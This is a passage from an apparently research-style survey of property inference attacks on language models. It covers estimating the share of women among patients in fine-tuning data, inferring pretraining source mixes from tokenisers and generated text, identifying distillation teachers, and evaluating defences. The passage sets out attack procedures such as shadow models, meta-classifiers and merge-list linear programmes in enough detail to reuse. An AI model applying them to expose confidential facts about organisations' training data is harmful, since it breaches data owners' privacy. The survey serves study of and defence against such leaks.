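The generation attack is the counting method with a suitable prompt. The attacker gives the model the opening of a patient's message, such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", and lets it continue. PropInfer used three such openings, generated 2,000 outputs for each, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each output as female, male or unclear. It then discarded the unclear outputs, calculated the share of women for each opening, and averaged the three shares.

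Estimating the proportion of women in the training data from a model's outputs worked very well after training on whole conversations. For Llama-3, the average error was 0.6 percentage points when the data were 30% women, and 1.3 points at both 50% and 70%. About 500 outputs brought the error below 2 points, and 1,000 brought it below 4 points for all three models.

When Llama-3 was trained on answers only, the corresponding errors were 23.6, 5.8 and 14.0 points. They average 14.5, slightly worse than the 13.3 from always answering 50%.

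Some features of the benchmark make the accurate results look a little better than an attacker could expect. It includes only conversations that make the patient's sex clear, which largely removes the bias from discarding unclear outputs. GPT-4o also supplied the labels that defined the true shares, so any consistent mistakes it makes would tend to cancel out. But people agreed with all 100 of the labels they checked, so labeling mistakes probably had little effect.

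The accuracy may also vary more from run to run than the main results suggest. In a separate test of Llama-3 at its default settings, again after training on whole conversations, the attack estimated the share of women in the data at 35.5% when it was actually 30%. That is an error of 5.5 percentage points, compared with 0.6 in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

#### The pull of pretraining

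When the training gives a model no reason to learn who the patients are, its outputs fall back on what it learned in pretraining. Before any fine-tuning on ChatDoctor, 64.2% of the patients Llama-1 wrote about were women. The figure was 67.7% for Pythia and 62.6% for Llama-3. A simple way to describe the effect of fine-tuning is

share in outputs = λ × share in the fine-tuning data + (1 − λ) × share before fine-tuning

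where λ is 1 if fine-tuning completely replaces the earlier habit and 0 if it has no effect. The error is then largest when the fine-tuning data differ most from what the model would have written anyway.

This fits Llama-1 quite well. When the model was trained on answers only, the attack's errors were 36.5 points at 30% women, 15.5 at 50% and 1.5 at 70%. If the attack overestimated the share in the first two cases, as seems almost certain, its estimates were about 67% and 65%, and the third was close to 70%. The outputs hardly changed with the data, so λ was near zero and the accurate result at 70% was a coincidence.

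The formula fits the other two models less well. By the same reasoning, the estimates for Pythia were about 77%, 73% and 80%, all above its original 68%. For Llama-3, they were probably about 54% for data with 30% women and 56% for data with 70%, both below its original 63%. Fine-tuning on answers evidently changed how often these models wrote about women, but the change had little to do with the share of women in the data.

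An attacker can partly check for this by giving the same prompts to the original pretrained model, if it is public. An estimate that matches the pretrained model's share may not reflect the fine-tuning data. The check would be inconclusive for the full ChatDoctor collection. Women make up 64.5% of the labelled conversations, so a model that had learned nothing from those conversations could still give nearly the right answer.

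#### Counting words instead of patients

PropInfer's other attack uses shadow models. It requires only that some words become more or less common in the outputs as the share of women in the training data changes, so the share of women in the outputs doesn't have to match the share in the training data.

1. From other ChatDoctor conversations, the attacker makes datasets with 20%, 30% and so on up to 80% women, and fine-tunes five or six shadow models for each share.
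2. The attacker has each shadow model write about 100,000 messages for each of the three openings and records what share of them contain each word.
3. The attacker keeps the words whose frequencies best track the share of women.
4. A meta-model built from decision trees learns to predict the share from these frequencies.
5. The attacker measures the same frequencies in the target's output and gives them to the meta-model.

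The large number of outputs is necessary because many useful words are rare. A word that appears in one message in a thousand will appear in only about two of 2,000 messages.

When Llama-1 was trained on whole conversations, the selected words were mostly obvious ones, such as "his", "her" and "female". When it was trained on answers only, they included "spotting" and "ovaries". For Llama-3, they included "cigarette" and "quit", which became less common as the share of women rose, perhaps because doctors discussed smoking more often with men. So the replies carry some information about who the patients were, even though the share of women in the outputs barely reflects it.

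The table gives the average error in percentage points over the three shares.

| Model | Whole conversations, generation | Whole conversations, word frequency | Answers only, generation | Answers only, word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 17.8 | 8.5 |
| Pythia | 3.8 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 14.5 | 8.8 |
| Always answering 50% | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

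When the models were trained on answers only, the word-frequency attack was the better of the two for every model. Its errors for Llama-3 ranged from 7.3 to 10.7 points, small enough that it would usually distinguish a dataset with 30% women from one with 70%. For Pythia, it did no better than the constant answer.

These figures probably overstate the accuracy of the word-frequency attack. The true shares of 30%, 50% and 70% were all among the seven shares used to train the meta-model, and a meta-model built from decision trees tends to return values close to those it was trained on. The results after training on whole conversations fit this pattern. At 50% women, for example, the errors for Llama-3 averaged 3.3 points with a standard deviation of 4.7, as they would if two of the three estimates were exactly right and the third was off by 10 points. With a true share of 35%, such a meta-model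 would often be wrong by at least 5 points.

The attack also requires much more computation. Fine-tuning one shadow model took 1.5 to 3 hours on two graphics processors, so fine-tuning 35 would take 105 to 210 processor-hours, not counting the time to generate text. A company or university could afford this, and it is far less computation than training a language model from scratch.

#### When the attacker has the wrong base model

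The shadow models share the target's pretraining, so the meta-model can learn how the share of women affects the words in one particular model's output. An attacker who doesn't know which pretrained model the developer started from loses this advantage. In one test, the researchers attacked Llama-1 with shadow models made from Llama-3.

The mismatch had little effect after training on whole conversations, because both models had learned to imitate the same patients. After training on answers only, the error rose from about 7 points to about 20, both when the true share of women was 30% and when it was 70%. Always guessing 50% would give an error of 20 points in either case, so the attack probably no longer provided any useful information.

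#### Diagnoses and childbirth

PropInfer also tested whether the generation attack could estimate how common certain medical concerns were in a dataset of 50,000 conversations. The results for Llama-3 were:

| Concern | True share | Share before fine-tuning | Error, whole conversations | Error, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental disorders | 5.1% | 1.7% | 0.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Digestive disorders | 12.7% | 8.0% | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
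| Childbirth | 10.6% | 0.3% | 4.6 points | 7.7 points |

Training only on the answers did much less to hide the first two concerns than to hide the share of women. The researchers suggest this is because doctors discuss the diagnosis in their replies, which are the part of the conversation the model learns to write. However, all the target models were trained on the same 50,000 conversations, so the test included only one true share for each concern. Unlike the tests with 30%, 50% and 70% women, it doesn't show how well the estimates would follow a change in that share.

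The category "childbirth" included pregnancy and infertility, and the attack badly underestimated its share of the dataset for all three models. Even when the models were trained on whole conversations, the errors were 7.0 points for Llama-1 and 6.2 for Pythia. The researchers suspect that safety training had made the models less likely to write about such subjects. This could apply to Llama-3, but Llama-1 and Pythia were released without safety training, and they too wrote about childbirth less than 1% of the time before fine-tuning on ChatDoctor. The prompts may be partly responsible, because people who are trying to conceive may not open with "I have a medical question". The attack would then be sampling from the wrong part of the dataset.

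#### Asking the model

The simplest attack is to ask the model what percentage of the patients in its training data were women. Pythia gave no answer. Llama-3's average error was about 13 percentage points after either kind of training, the same error as always answering 50%.

The answers about diagnoses were erratic. Llama-1 was within 0.2 percentage points of the true share of digestive disorders but 9.2 points off for childbirth. Its answer for digestive disorders was the same in all three fine-tuned copies, so it looks more like a stock answer that happened to be right than an estimate from the training data. A model can write about women at the rate they appear in its training data without being able to report that rate, because none of the conversations state it and the model has no record of the dataset from which to count.

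Another attack, similar to the earlier threshold test, used how well the model predicted conversations with women and with men. It usually did worse than the constant answer. For Llama-3, its average error was 14.6 points after training on whole conversations and 19.1 after training on answers only.

### Newer models and other prompts

The same research group (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) tested alignment, which is further training to steer a model's outputs, as a defence in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*. They first repeated the attacks on undefended models to measure how much those models leaked. For Llama-1 on ChatDoctor, the generation attack was off by 3.5 points after training on whole conversations and 18 points after training on answers only, close to the original results.

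With four new opening prompts, the average error for models trained on whole conversations ranged from 2.6 to 7.2 points. The largest error came from "Hi doctor, I have a health concern", which is almost the same as one of the original prompts. The attacker can't tell in advance which wording will work best, so averaging over several is sensible.

Their test on a newer model, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, was less favourable to the attacker. The model learned to do medical calculations, and the attacker tried to estimate how many of its 3,000 training examples used a particular formula for kidney function. The true share was 3%, 5% or 7%. After training on whole examples, the generation attack was off by 1.0 percentage points on average, compared with 1.3 for always answering 5%. Most of the attack's accuracy therefore came from the narrow range of possible answers.

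When the model was trained on answers only, the error was about 21 points, so the model must have produced the kidney formula far more often than it appeared in the training data. When asked for any calculation, the model often produced body mass index, so Huang and colleagues had to forbid it in the prompt. The outputs then reflected the model's next most likely calculation, which is a poor guide to what was in the dataset.

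*QuanText* (Wang, Lin and Fanti, 2026) fine-tuned a slightly newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, on political tweets and ChatDoctor conversations under differential privacy, which protects only individual records. Counting labelled outputs still gave estimates with low error.

All of these language models have about 8 billion parameters or fewer, which makes them much smaller than the leading commercial models of late 2026. It is unclear whether larger models would leak more. A larger model may imitate its fine-tuning data more closely, which would help the attacker. But commercial models also go through extensive further training, which can make them favour a few typical answers, as Qwen did with body mass index.

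The attacker in these experiments also knew a good deal about the target. The prompts imitated the openings of real training messages, and each model was fine-tuned on only one dataset. A company's assistant might learn from customer messages, manuals and artificial examples together. If the manuals never mention a customer's sex, the counting method can still estimate the share of women among the customers. If the artificial examples describe equal numbers of women and men, the estimate will move toward 50%, and the attacker won't be able to tell from the outputs alone how much of the data was real.

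## Estimating the mix of sources behind a language model

Developers of leading language models rarely disclose how much of the pretraining text came from web pages, books, computer code or each human language. Outsiders have estimated these shares from the model's tokeniser, which developers often publish, and from the text the model writes when given no topic. Many developers now also train models on text written by another company's model, and researchers can sometimes work out which model.

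### Reading the tokeniser

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program that splits text into tokens is the tokeniser, and nearly all modern language models use one built by byte-pair encoding. The developer takes a large sample of text, splits each word into single bytes (roughly, letters) and then repeats three steps:

1. Count every pair of neighbouring tokens.
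2. Merge the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs.
3. Add that merge to a list, and start again with the merged text.

The result is an ordered list of merges, often 100,000 or more. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the order to work out what the sample contained. For example, the 52nd merge in the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-4o joins a semicolon to a line break. That pair must have been the most frequent left after 51 merges, which would be very unlikely without a lot of computer code in the sample.

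Suppose a developer builds a tokeniser from English and Spanish text, and only three pairs of letters are common enough to be merged first. The counts per 10,000 pairs (invented for this example) are:

| Pair | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 300 | 0 |
| e + n | 150 | 250 |
| d + e | 80 | 280 |

If α is the share of English, the mixture contains 300α of "th", 250 − 100α of "en" and 280 − 200α of "de". If the first merge on the list is "en", then "en" must have been at least as common as "th", so α is at most 62.5%, and at least as common as "de", so α is at least 30%.

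The attacker now applies that merge and counts again. Fewer "de" pairs remain, because the "e" in words like "garden" and "orden" is now part of "en". If 70 remain in English and 240 in Spanish, and the second merge is "th", then 300α must be at least 240 − 170α, so α is at least 51%. The first two merges put the share of English between 51% and 62.5%, and thousands of later merges can narrow the range further.

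In general, each step gives an inequality for every pair p that lost to the chosen merge m:

Σ αᵢ cᵢ(m) ≥ Σ αᵢ cᵢ(p)

Here αᵢ is the share of category i, and cᵢ is how often a pair occurs in that category after the earlier merges. The attacker counts pairs in samples of text other than the developer's, so some of the inequalities will conflict. A linear programme therefore finds the shares that minimise the total violation.

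The attack requires only the merge list and sample text for each category, so it can be done without querying the model. Companies often publish merge lists even for closed models so that customers can estimate what a query will cost, though Anthropic stopped doing so with Claude 3.

On tokenisers that Hayase and colleagues built themselves, estimates of the mix of five languages were typically off by about 0.02 percentage points. Estimates for five kinds of English source (web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code), which share most of their vocabulary, were typically off by about 1.3 points. Random guessing would be off by about 20 points in both cases.

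They then applied the method to commercial tokenisers, all of them now several years old:

- **GPT-2:** 99.1% English, made up mostly of web pages (83.6% of the total) and books (15.4%).
- **GPT-3.5:** 62.6% code and only 3.2% text in languages other than English.
- **Llama 3:** 48.5% non-English text and 30.2% code. These figures cover only the 27,744 merges that Meta added to a list of 100,000 copied from GPT-3.5.

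The estimates describe the text used to build the tokeniser, which may differ from the text used to train the model. For the first Llama model, the attack gave 23.1% books and 11.3% web pages, whereas Meta had reported that the model's training data were 4.5% books and about 82% web pages. Hayase and colleagues suggest that Meta built the tokeniser mainly from books because books use more standard vocabulary. A bigger problem is that some models reuse another model's tokeniser. The first version of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, uses a tokeniser from an older model, so the merge list contains no evidence about OLMo's data.

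The figures for books may also be too high. Hayase and colleagues estimated that books made up between 7% and 26% of the training data for every commercial tokeniser they studied, even GPT-2's, although OpenAI had collected GPT-2's data from web pages linked on Reddit. Some of those pages did contain books, but pages that people choose to link to are probably also better edited than the average web page, and the programme might fit them best by mixing in some books. A mismatch between the attacker's samples and the developer's text does increase the error. When Hayase and colleagues used pair counts from Wikipedia articles to analyse tokenisers built from web pages, the typical error for ten languages rose from about 0.015 points to 1.7, and languages are much easier to tell apart than books and well-edited web pages.

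### Letting the model write freely

The second approach applies the counting method from the previous section to pretraining data. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) prompted a model with a random token, sorted the outputs by source, and estimated proportions close to the known ones for most sources.

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, did this on a larger scale as part of a study of 92 open models. They gave each model nothing but the marker that begins a text, let it write 5,000 to 10,000 texts, and had GPT-4o mini sort these into web, code, books, reference and academic text. To check the approach, they took models trained on three open text collections and compared what the models wrote with what the collections contained:

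| Feature | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Web text | 0.92 |
| Reference text | 0.83 |
| Academic text | 0.82 |
| Code | 0.68 |
| Books | 0.37 |
| Frequency of conjunctions | 0.69 |
| Frequency of question words | 0.55 |
| Length of text | 0.21 |

Most of the correlation for web text could come from telling one collection of training data, RefinedWeb, apart from two mixed ones. The reported p-values imply that there were 28 models, but these were trained on only three collections, and RefinedWeb consists entirely of web pages. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the estimated shares are right. If the share of code in every model's output were exactly half the share in its training data, the correlation for code would be perfect even though every estimate would be too low by half.

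Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, estimated each source's share of the model's output and corrected for labelling mistakes. They first ran their classifier on text of known origin to learn how often it gives each label to text from each source. If C is the table of these rates and π is the list of true shares in the model's output, the shares of the classifier's labels should equal Cᵀπ on average. They then solved for the π that best matches the label shares they observed. This method extends the earlier correction, for a labeller who mistakes some women for men, to any number of categories.

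Their score is the overlap between the estimated and true mixes, which is 100% minus half the sum of the absolute errors. With six broad sources it was 94–95% for three of the first four models tested and 79% for the other, an open model called Amber. But most of these models had similar training data, dominated by web pages, so a good score doesn't require much information from the model. Someone who ignored the model and always answered with the first Llama's published mix would have done about as well:

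| Model | LLMSurgeon | Always answering with Llama's mix |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.5% | 90.7% |
| OLMo-2 | 89.2% | 86.1% |
| OLMo-3 | 86.4% | 89.2% |
| Amber | 78.9% | 81.2% |

Luo and colleagues ran a better test by training small models on three different mixes of seven sources to see whether the estimates changed with the data. The overlap between the estimated and true mixes was 87.5% for a mix made up mostly of web pages. It was only 50.2% for one that was 70% books, where answering with the mix from their most balanced model would have scored 50%. The method tracked toxic text better. When they replaced 5%, 10% and 20% of the training text with toxic text, the estimates were 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%.

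Finer categories were much harder to estimate. Overlap fell to 62–66% with 17 sources and 30% with 87 programming languages. For StarCoder, a model trained on code, the estimated share of Java was zero, while the true share was 13%. Estimates for small sources also tended to be close to zero. Scientific papers from arXiv were about 2.5% of the first Llama's data, but the estimate was 0.07%.

Some of the error may come from counting generated texts rather than tokens. Published mixes usually give each source's share of the tokens, but a model generating without a prompt should begin a book about as often as books appear among its training documents. One book can contain as many tokens as hundreds of web pages, so even a model that imitated its training data perfectly would generate too few books to match their share of the tokens. An accurate estimate for books could therefore be partly luck.

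Anyone who can get enough text from a model can use this approach, but it works best on a base model, which has had no training after pretraining. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues excluded models with further training, and Luo and colleagues warn that such training may move the outputs away from the original mix. A chat assistant has learned to answer questions, and its service usually adds instructions before the user's text, so an outsider may be unable to give it an empty prompt. The choice of prompt matters even for base models. On OLMo-1B, overlap fell from 94.5% with neutral prompts to 22.7% with prompts that asked for explanations.

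If the developer has released the model's weights, an outsider may not need its outputs to estimate the mix. *WARP* (2026) estimates the mix of subject areas in a model's fine-tuning data from the weights alone.

### Identifying the teacher model

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This is a cheap way to copy abilities, and some companies prohibit it in their terms of service. Identifying the teacher is a form of origin inference in which the source is a model.

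Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, distilled five open models into copies of GPT-2 and tried to match each student with its teacher. The obvious methods failed. Similarity between the student's and teacher's texts was almost useless, and the student's text was not reliably more predictable under the true teacher than under the other candidates.

Sentence structure worked better. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the old car stopped" becomes "determiner, adjective, noun, verb". They took the 50 most common sequences of four parts of speech and trained a simple classifier to recognise a teacher from the sequences in a text. Across seven datasets of summaries, answers and instructions, it picked the right teacher 51–71% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Short sequences of words did slightly worse, at 44–68%. These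 figures seem to be for single texts. If so, combining many texts from one student should identify its teacher more reliably.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) got much higher accuracy in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. Suppose a student's average loss per token is 0.50 on teacher A's text and 0.40 on teacher B's. The lower loss on B's text could mean that B was the teacher, or only that B's text is easier to predict. If the earlier version's losses were 0.80 and 0.45, training lowered the loss by 0.30 on A's text but only 0.05 on B's, which suggests that A was the teacher.

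Given four candidate teachers, this method identified the correct one for all 19 students that the researchers had distilled themselves, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Given ten candidates, it identified the teacher of all seven publicly released models they tested, each distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. In one experiment, the signal appeared after a student had trained on 32 of the teacher's answers.

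The tester needs more access than in the previous method. Both versions of the student must return the probability they assign to text the tester supplies, and many commercial services don't offer this. The tester also needs the teacher's full output. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and when Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, accuracy on the released models fell from 100% to zero. Companies often hide this working, which would make their models hard to identify as teachers. An unusual prompt during distillation can also make the teacher harder to identify. When the researchers made Llama answer in a special format, the method identified it for only two of four students. This rose to three of four after they showed Llama examples of the student's writing.

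If the teacher is already known, a similar comparison can show where its influence appears. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares the probabilities that the teacher, the original student and the distilled model give to each sentence the distilled model writes. It attributes a sentence to the teacher if the teacher gives it a much higher probability than the original student does. It classes other sentences as the student's own, as common to both, or as patterns that both already had and distillation strengthened. The teacher's sentences were most frequent near the start of an answer, where the model analyses the question and makes a plan.

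### The teacher's own training data

Distillation also makes the teacher's training data harder to identify. A company might train an image generator on photographs it had no right to use, then release only a faster student trained on the generator's pictures and not on the photographs themselves.

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models*, tested this with students that produce a picture in one step instead of many. Three methods for detecting individual training images worked on the teachers but did little better than chance on the students. Comparing whole sets of images still worked:

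1. The auditor generates pictures with the student, and collects the suspected images and a reference set that the teacher certainly did not train on.
2. The auditor draws random subsets of all three and measures how far the generated pictures are from each of the other two.
3. After many repetitions, the auditor counts how often the suspected images were closer than the reference images.

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy. If k measures the similarity of two pictures, the squared distance between sets X and Y is

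average k within X + average k within Y − 2 × average k between X and Y

which is near zero when pictures from different sets are as similar as pictures from the same set. The test was right almost 100% of the time when all the suspected images had been in the teacher's training data, and about 92% of the time when only 30% had. With the smallest sets, of 600 suspected and 1,200 reference images, accuracy was 83%. Guessing would give 50%.

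Li and colleagues made the training and reference sets by splitting each collection at random, so both came from the same distribution. Whatever made the student's pictures closer to one half must have come from the particular images in it. What survives is therefore more likely to be weak traces of many images, which the test pools as dataset inference does, than a trace of the distribution, as Li and colleagues describe it. A real auditor would rarely have such a well-matched reference set, and would also need the student's weights, which Li and colleagues assume are available.

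### When the true source is not on the list

Most of these methods choose from a list, and the true source may not be on it. The classifier of Wadhwa and colleagues always picks one of five candidate teachers, even if the student learned from a sixth model. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) also treats the task as multiple choice, though it notes that a score threshold would make it possible to reject a candidate.

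Estimates of a mix have the same problem, though it is less obvious. The shares must add up to 100%, so the share of a missing source goes to the others. If the tokeniser in the earlier example had also used French text, in which "en" and "de" are common, the programme would probably have counted much of it as Spanish. Hayase and colleagues left out between 1 and 50 of 112 languages and found that estimates for the rest got worse but remained much better than random. A missing language should also make the inequalities harder to satisfy, which could alert an attacker. Luo and colleagues' method has no such check, and they acknowledge that it can't discover a source outside its list.

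Adding a source to the list can make the estimate worse if it is too similar to one already there. C4 is a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. When Luo and colleagues listed the two separately, overlap for the smaller of two Llama models fell from 95% to 42%.

Rawat and colleagues tested the missing-source problem by removing the true teacher from the candidates. They accept the top candidate only if it beats the second by a margin set using students whose teachers are known, and only if the result holds on two separate sets of questions. Otherwise, the answer is "none of these".

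| Students tested | Teacher identified when listed | Wrong teacher named when the true one was removed |
|---|---|---|
| 19 made for the study, with other students of the same teacher used to set the margin | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| The same 19, with no students of that teacher used to set the margin | Not reported as a total | 5 of 19 |
| 7 released students of DeepSeek-R1, with the other six used to set the margin | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

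The second row is closest to a real investigation, because a tester who hasn't thought of the true teacher won't have used its students to set the margin. In that row, the method picked the wrong model about a quarter of the time. The third row looks better, but its margin was set using other R1 students. Seven cases are also too few to establish a low error rate. A method that is wrong 35% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in seven independent tests.

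Rawat and colleagues also applied their method to models whose teachers are unknown. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released two months after R1. They compared QwQ-32B with a preview of QwQ from before R1's release, so the timing is consistent with R1 being a teacher. For R1, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. GPT-OSS, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI, had no suitable earlier version, so the researchers used the much older GPT-2 XL. They call all these results preliminary, partly because the candidates may have learned from one another. If R1 had learned from o1, for example, a student of o1 might look like a student of R1.

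## Defences and their cost

Differential privacy, the best-known protection for training data, hides individual records rather than totals, so it does little to conceal a property such as the share of women among a hospital's patients. Other defences change that share in the training data or train the model not to reveal it. They work better in experiments, but the hospital has to know in advance which property to hide, and few researchers have tested them against attackers who adapt to the defence.

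### Why hiding one record doesn't hide a ratio

A training procedure is differentially private if replacing any one record changes the probability of every possible outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance called δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Developers usually achieve this by capping each record's influence on each weight update and then adding random noise.

If a hospital with 10,000 patients used differential privacy with ε = 1 to publish how many of them are women, the standard method would add noise with an average size of one patient. The published share of women would be off by about 0.01 percentage points, so the hospital could reveal the true share almost exactly and still protect every patient.

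Changing the share of women from 50% to 20% means replacing 3,000 records. The guarantee extends to groups of records, but ε grows in proportion to the size of the group. With ε = 1, the limit would be a factor of e³⁰⁰⁰, which is too large to offer any practical protection. Small sources get some protection under the same rule. If a clinic supplied five records and ε is 0.12, the ε for the whole group is 0.6. Leaving δ aside, if the clinic was equally likely to have contributed or not, no test could correctly determine which was true more than about 65% of the time. For a clinic with 50 records, that ceiling rises above 99%.

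Suri and colleagues trained census models with this kind of noise and ran the KL attack on them to measure the effect on a ratio. Their attack accuracies here and below are averages over ten comparisons, each between a 50% share and another share.

| Training | Task accuracy | Attack accuracy, ordinary shadow models | Attack accuracy, shadow models with the same noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 77.9% | 82.5% | – |
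| ε = 1.0 | 77.0% | 69.3% | 86.4% |
| ε = 0.12 | 75.6% | 73.4% | 91.5% |

The noise added in differentially private training seems to help against an attacker whose shadow models are trained without it. Most of that protection comes from the mismatch between the shadow models and the target, and disappears when the attacker trains the shadow models with differential privacy too. Attackers can do this easily because organisations that release differentially private models often publish their value of ε.

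The last column doesn't prove that noise increases leakage. At ε = 1.0 with matching shadow models, average accuracy was higher than without differential privacy, but average n_leaked was lower (2.9 compared with 4.2). The two averages can move in opposite directions because n_leaked rises steeply as accuracy approaches 100%, so a few nearly perfect results can dominate its average.

Two other experiments also suggest that differential privacy gives little protection against these attacks. Naidu trained models only on men and measured how much less accurate they were on women, the signal that the loss test uses. The gap was 14.3 percentage points without differential privacy and 13.2 points at ε = 1. In the experiments on tweets and medical conversations described earlier, Wang and colleagues, who developed QuanText, found that the counting attack's low error barely changed as ε fell from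 4 to 1. They explain that the noise averages to about zero over many records, so it has little effect on a proportion.

#### Wrong labels and altered images

A trainer can also add noise to the data. When Suri and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in the census data, attack accuracy fell from 82.5% to 78.9%. Flipping 40% lowered it to 70.0% and reduced task accuracy by three points. The attack still worked well when women were a very small or very large share of the records. On X-rays, flipping 20% of the labels left attack accuracy at 95.7%. On celebrity photographs, flipping 40% left a classifier that did only slightly better than guessing.

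Adversarial training on images altered to mislead the model had a less predictable effect. Moderate changes to the celebrity photographs raised the attack's accuracy at inferring the share of women, from 85.3% to 88.3%. Larger changes lowered it to 58.9%, but also lowered task accuracy from 91.6% to 75.7%. Suri and colleagues conclude that these defences work mainly by preventing the model from learning the distribution well, which is the goal of training.

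### Changing the ratio before training

The hospital can instead change the share of women in the training data, so that querying the model can't directly reveal the original share. If 7,000 of its 10,000 patients are women, it can discard 4,000 women's records at random and train on 3,000 records of each sex. Alternatively, it can keep every record and duplicate men's records until there are 7,000 of each.

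| Data and property | No defence | Discarding | Duplicating | Discarding, copied by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, women | 82.5% | 56.7% | 51.9% | 80.4% |
| Hand X-rays, younger children | 99.8% | 59.1% | 60.2% | 50.0% |
| Celebrity photographs, women | 85.3% | 53.7% | 53.8% | 64.7% |

In these tests by Suri and colleagues, resampling lowered task accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points, and they call it the only reliably effective defence they tried. The last column weakens that conclusion for census data, where an attacker who applied the same discarding procedure to the shadow models recovered almost all of the attack's lost accuracy.

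The size of the training set may be part of the reason. A hospital that started with 10,000 patients, 20% of them women, would have only 4,000 records after balancing them, while one that started with equal numbers would keep all 10,000. An attack may detect that difference, as in the flawed early experiments. The hospital could prevent this by cutting its data to a size fixed in advance, but it would have to discard records even when they were already balanced.

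Suri and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows some of the hospital's original patients and uses membership inference to see which of them remain in the training data. In the hospital with 7,000 women, all of the men's records and about 43% of the women's would remain, so the attacker could calculate the original share of women from these two rates. In practice, membership inference was too unreliable for this to work well. The attack was right 57.1% of the time on census data and 65.9% on X-rays, where the attacker knew an unrealistically large part of the training data.

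Duplicating records avoids discarding data but may leave other traces, because a model tends to fit repeated records more closely. Suri and colleagues added altered copies of photographs instead of exact ones. This did not affect task accuracy, but the attack was right 61.0% of the time, more often than with either simpler method.

Resampling can also make a model less fair. On the X-rays, it raised precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) for some groups and lowered it for others, by as much as 20%. The hospital also has to choose which property to balance. If a veterans' hospital balanced the sexes, the data would still reflect the patients' typical ages and illnesses, and an attacker who recognised them could still guess that most of the original patients were men.

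### Training the model to mislead an attacker

In some defences, the trainer builds a meta-classifier, as an attacker would, and then adjusts the model until the meta-classifier can no longer infer the property of the training data.

*Lessons Learned* applied this idea to finished models whose weights an attacker can read. Its method, called property unlearning, works as follows.

1. The owner trains thousands of shadow models on data with each of two candidate properties, then trains a meta-classifier on their weights.
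2. The owner gives the meta-classifier the weights of the model to be protected and calculates which small changes would move its answer towards 50% for each candidate.
3. The owner makes those changes. If they don't bring the answer closer to 50%, the owner undoes them and tries again with smaller ones.
4. The owner repeats this until the meta-classifier can't choose.

This defeated the chosen meta-classifier on all three datasets and reduced task accuracy by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points on average, but other meta-classifiers could still infer the property. The researchers applied the defence to 200 digit-recognition models against 15 meta-classifiers in turn, then tested the models with new meta-classifiers that had not been used in the process. Some of the new meta-classifiers were still confidently right about most or all of the models and others were confidently wrong, so their average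 output of nearly 50% did not mean that the defence had worked. An analysis of two meta-classifiers suggested that they relied on different weights, so changing the weights used by one left the other's evidence in place.

The researchers also tried altering the data before training. On census records, the attack's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 63.5% when they removed the sex column, and to 61.5% when they trained on artificial records modelled on the real ones. Task accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points across the methods they tried on these records. They expect that an attacker who prepares the shadow models' data in the same way would do better, but they did not test this.

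#### Penalising a readable ratio during training

There is less for a defender to hide when the attacker sees only the model's answers. Stock and colleagues (2024) built a defence for this case into the training itself. They also call it adversarial training, although it doesn't involve misleading inputs. The model minimises

(1 − λ) × (error on the task)² + λ × (meta-classifier's estimate − chosen share)²

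so it pays a penalty whenever the meta-classifier's estimate moves away from a share the trainer has chosen, here 50%. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

With λ = 0.15, the attack's R² fell from 0.63 to 0.07 on face photographs and from 0.64 to 0.07 on CIFAR10. Task accuracy fell by less than 0.2 percentage points on average. A second meta-classifier for the same property did no better than the one used in training, so this defence, unlike property unlearning, generalised to a new meta-classifier.

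However, a low R² doesn't prove that the information is gone. If the attacker's estimates rose steadily from 48.5% to 51.5% as the true share rose from 10% to 90%, R² would be only about 0.07. An attacker who knew that the defence compressed the estimates could still rescale them to recover the true share. Real estimates are noisier, so the remaining leak may well be small. Stock and colleagues could have measured it by training the attacker's shadow models with the same penalty, but they did not.

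### Fair fine-tuning

Attacks such as the loss test rely on a model performing better for one group than another, so making it equally accurate for both should weaken them. Naidu (2026) takes a model trained on one group, say men, and trains it further on women's records, with a penalty if its true and false positive rates differ between the sexes. The method also mixes in men's records from the original data, equal to 20% of the number of women's records, because the model otherwise loses its ability to classify men.

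In census data, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 14.3 to 2.5 percentage points, and the gap between white and non-white people fell from 15.3 to 3.7. The gap fell from 5.2 to 0.9 for online biographies but rose slightly, from 2.0 to 3.4, for criminal defendants in the COMPAS dataset. But task accuracy on the group the model originally learned from also fell, by 3.9 points in the census test on sex and by 8.6 points in the test on race.

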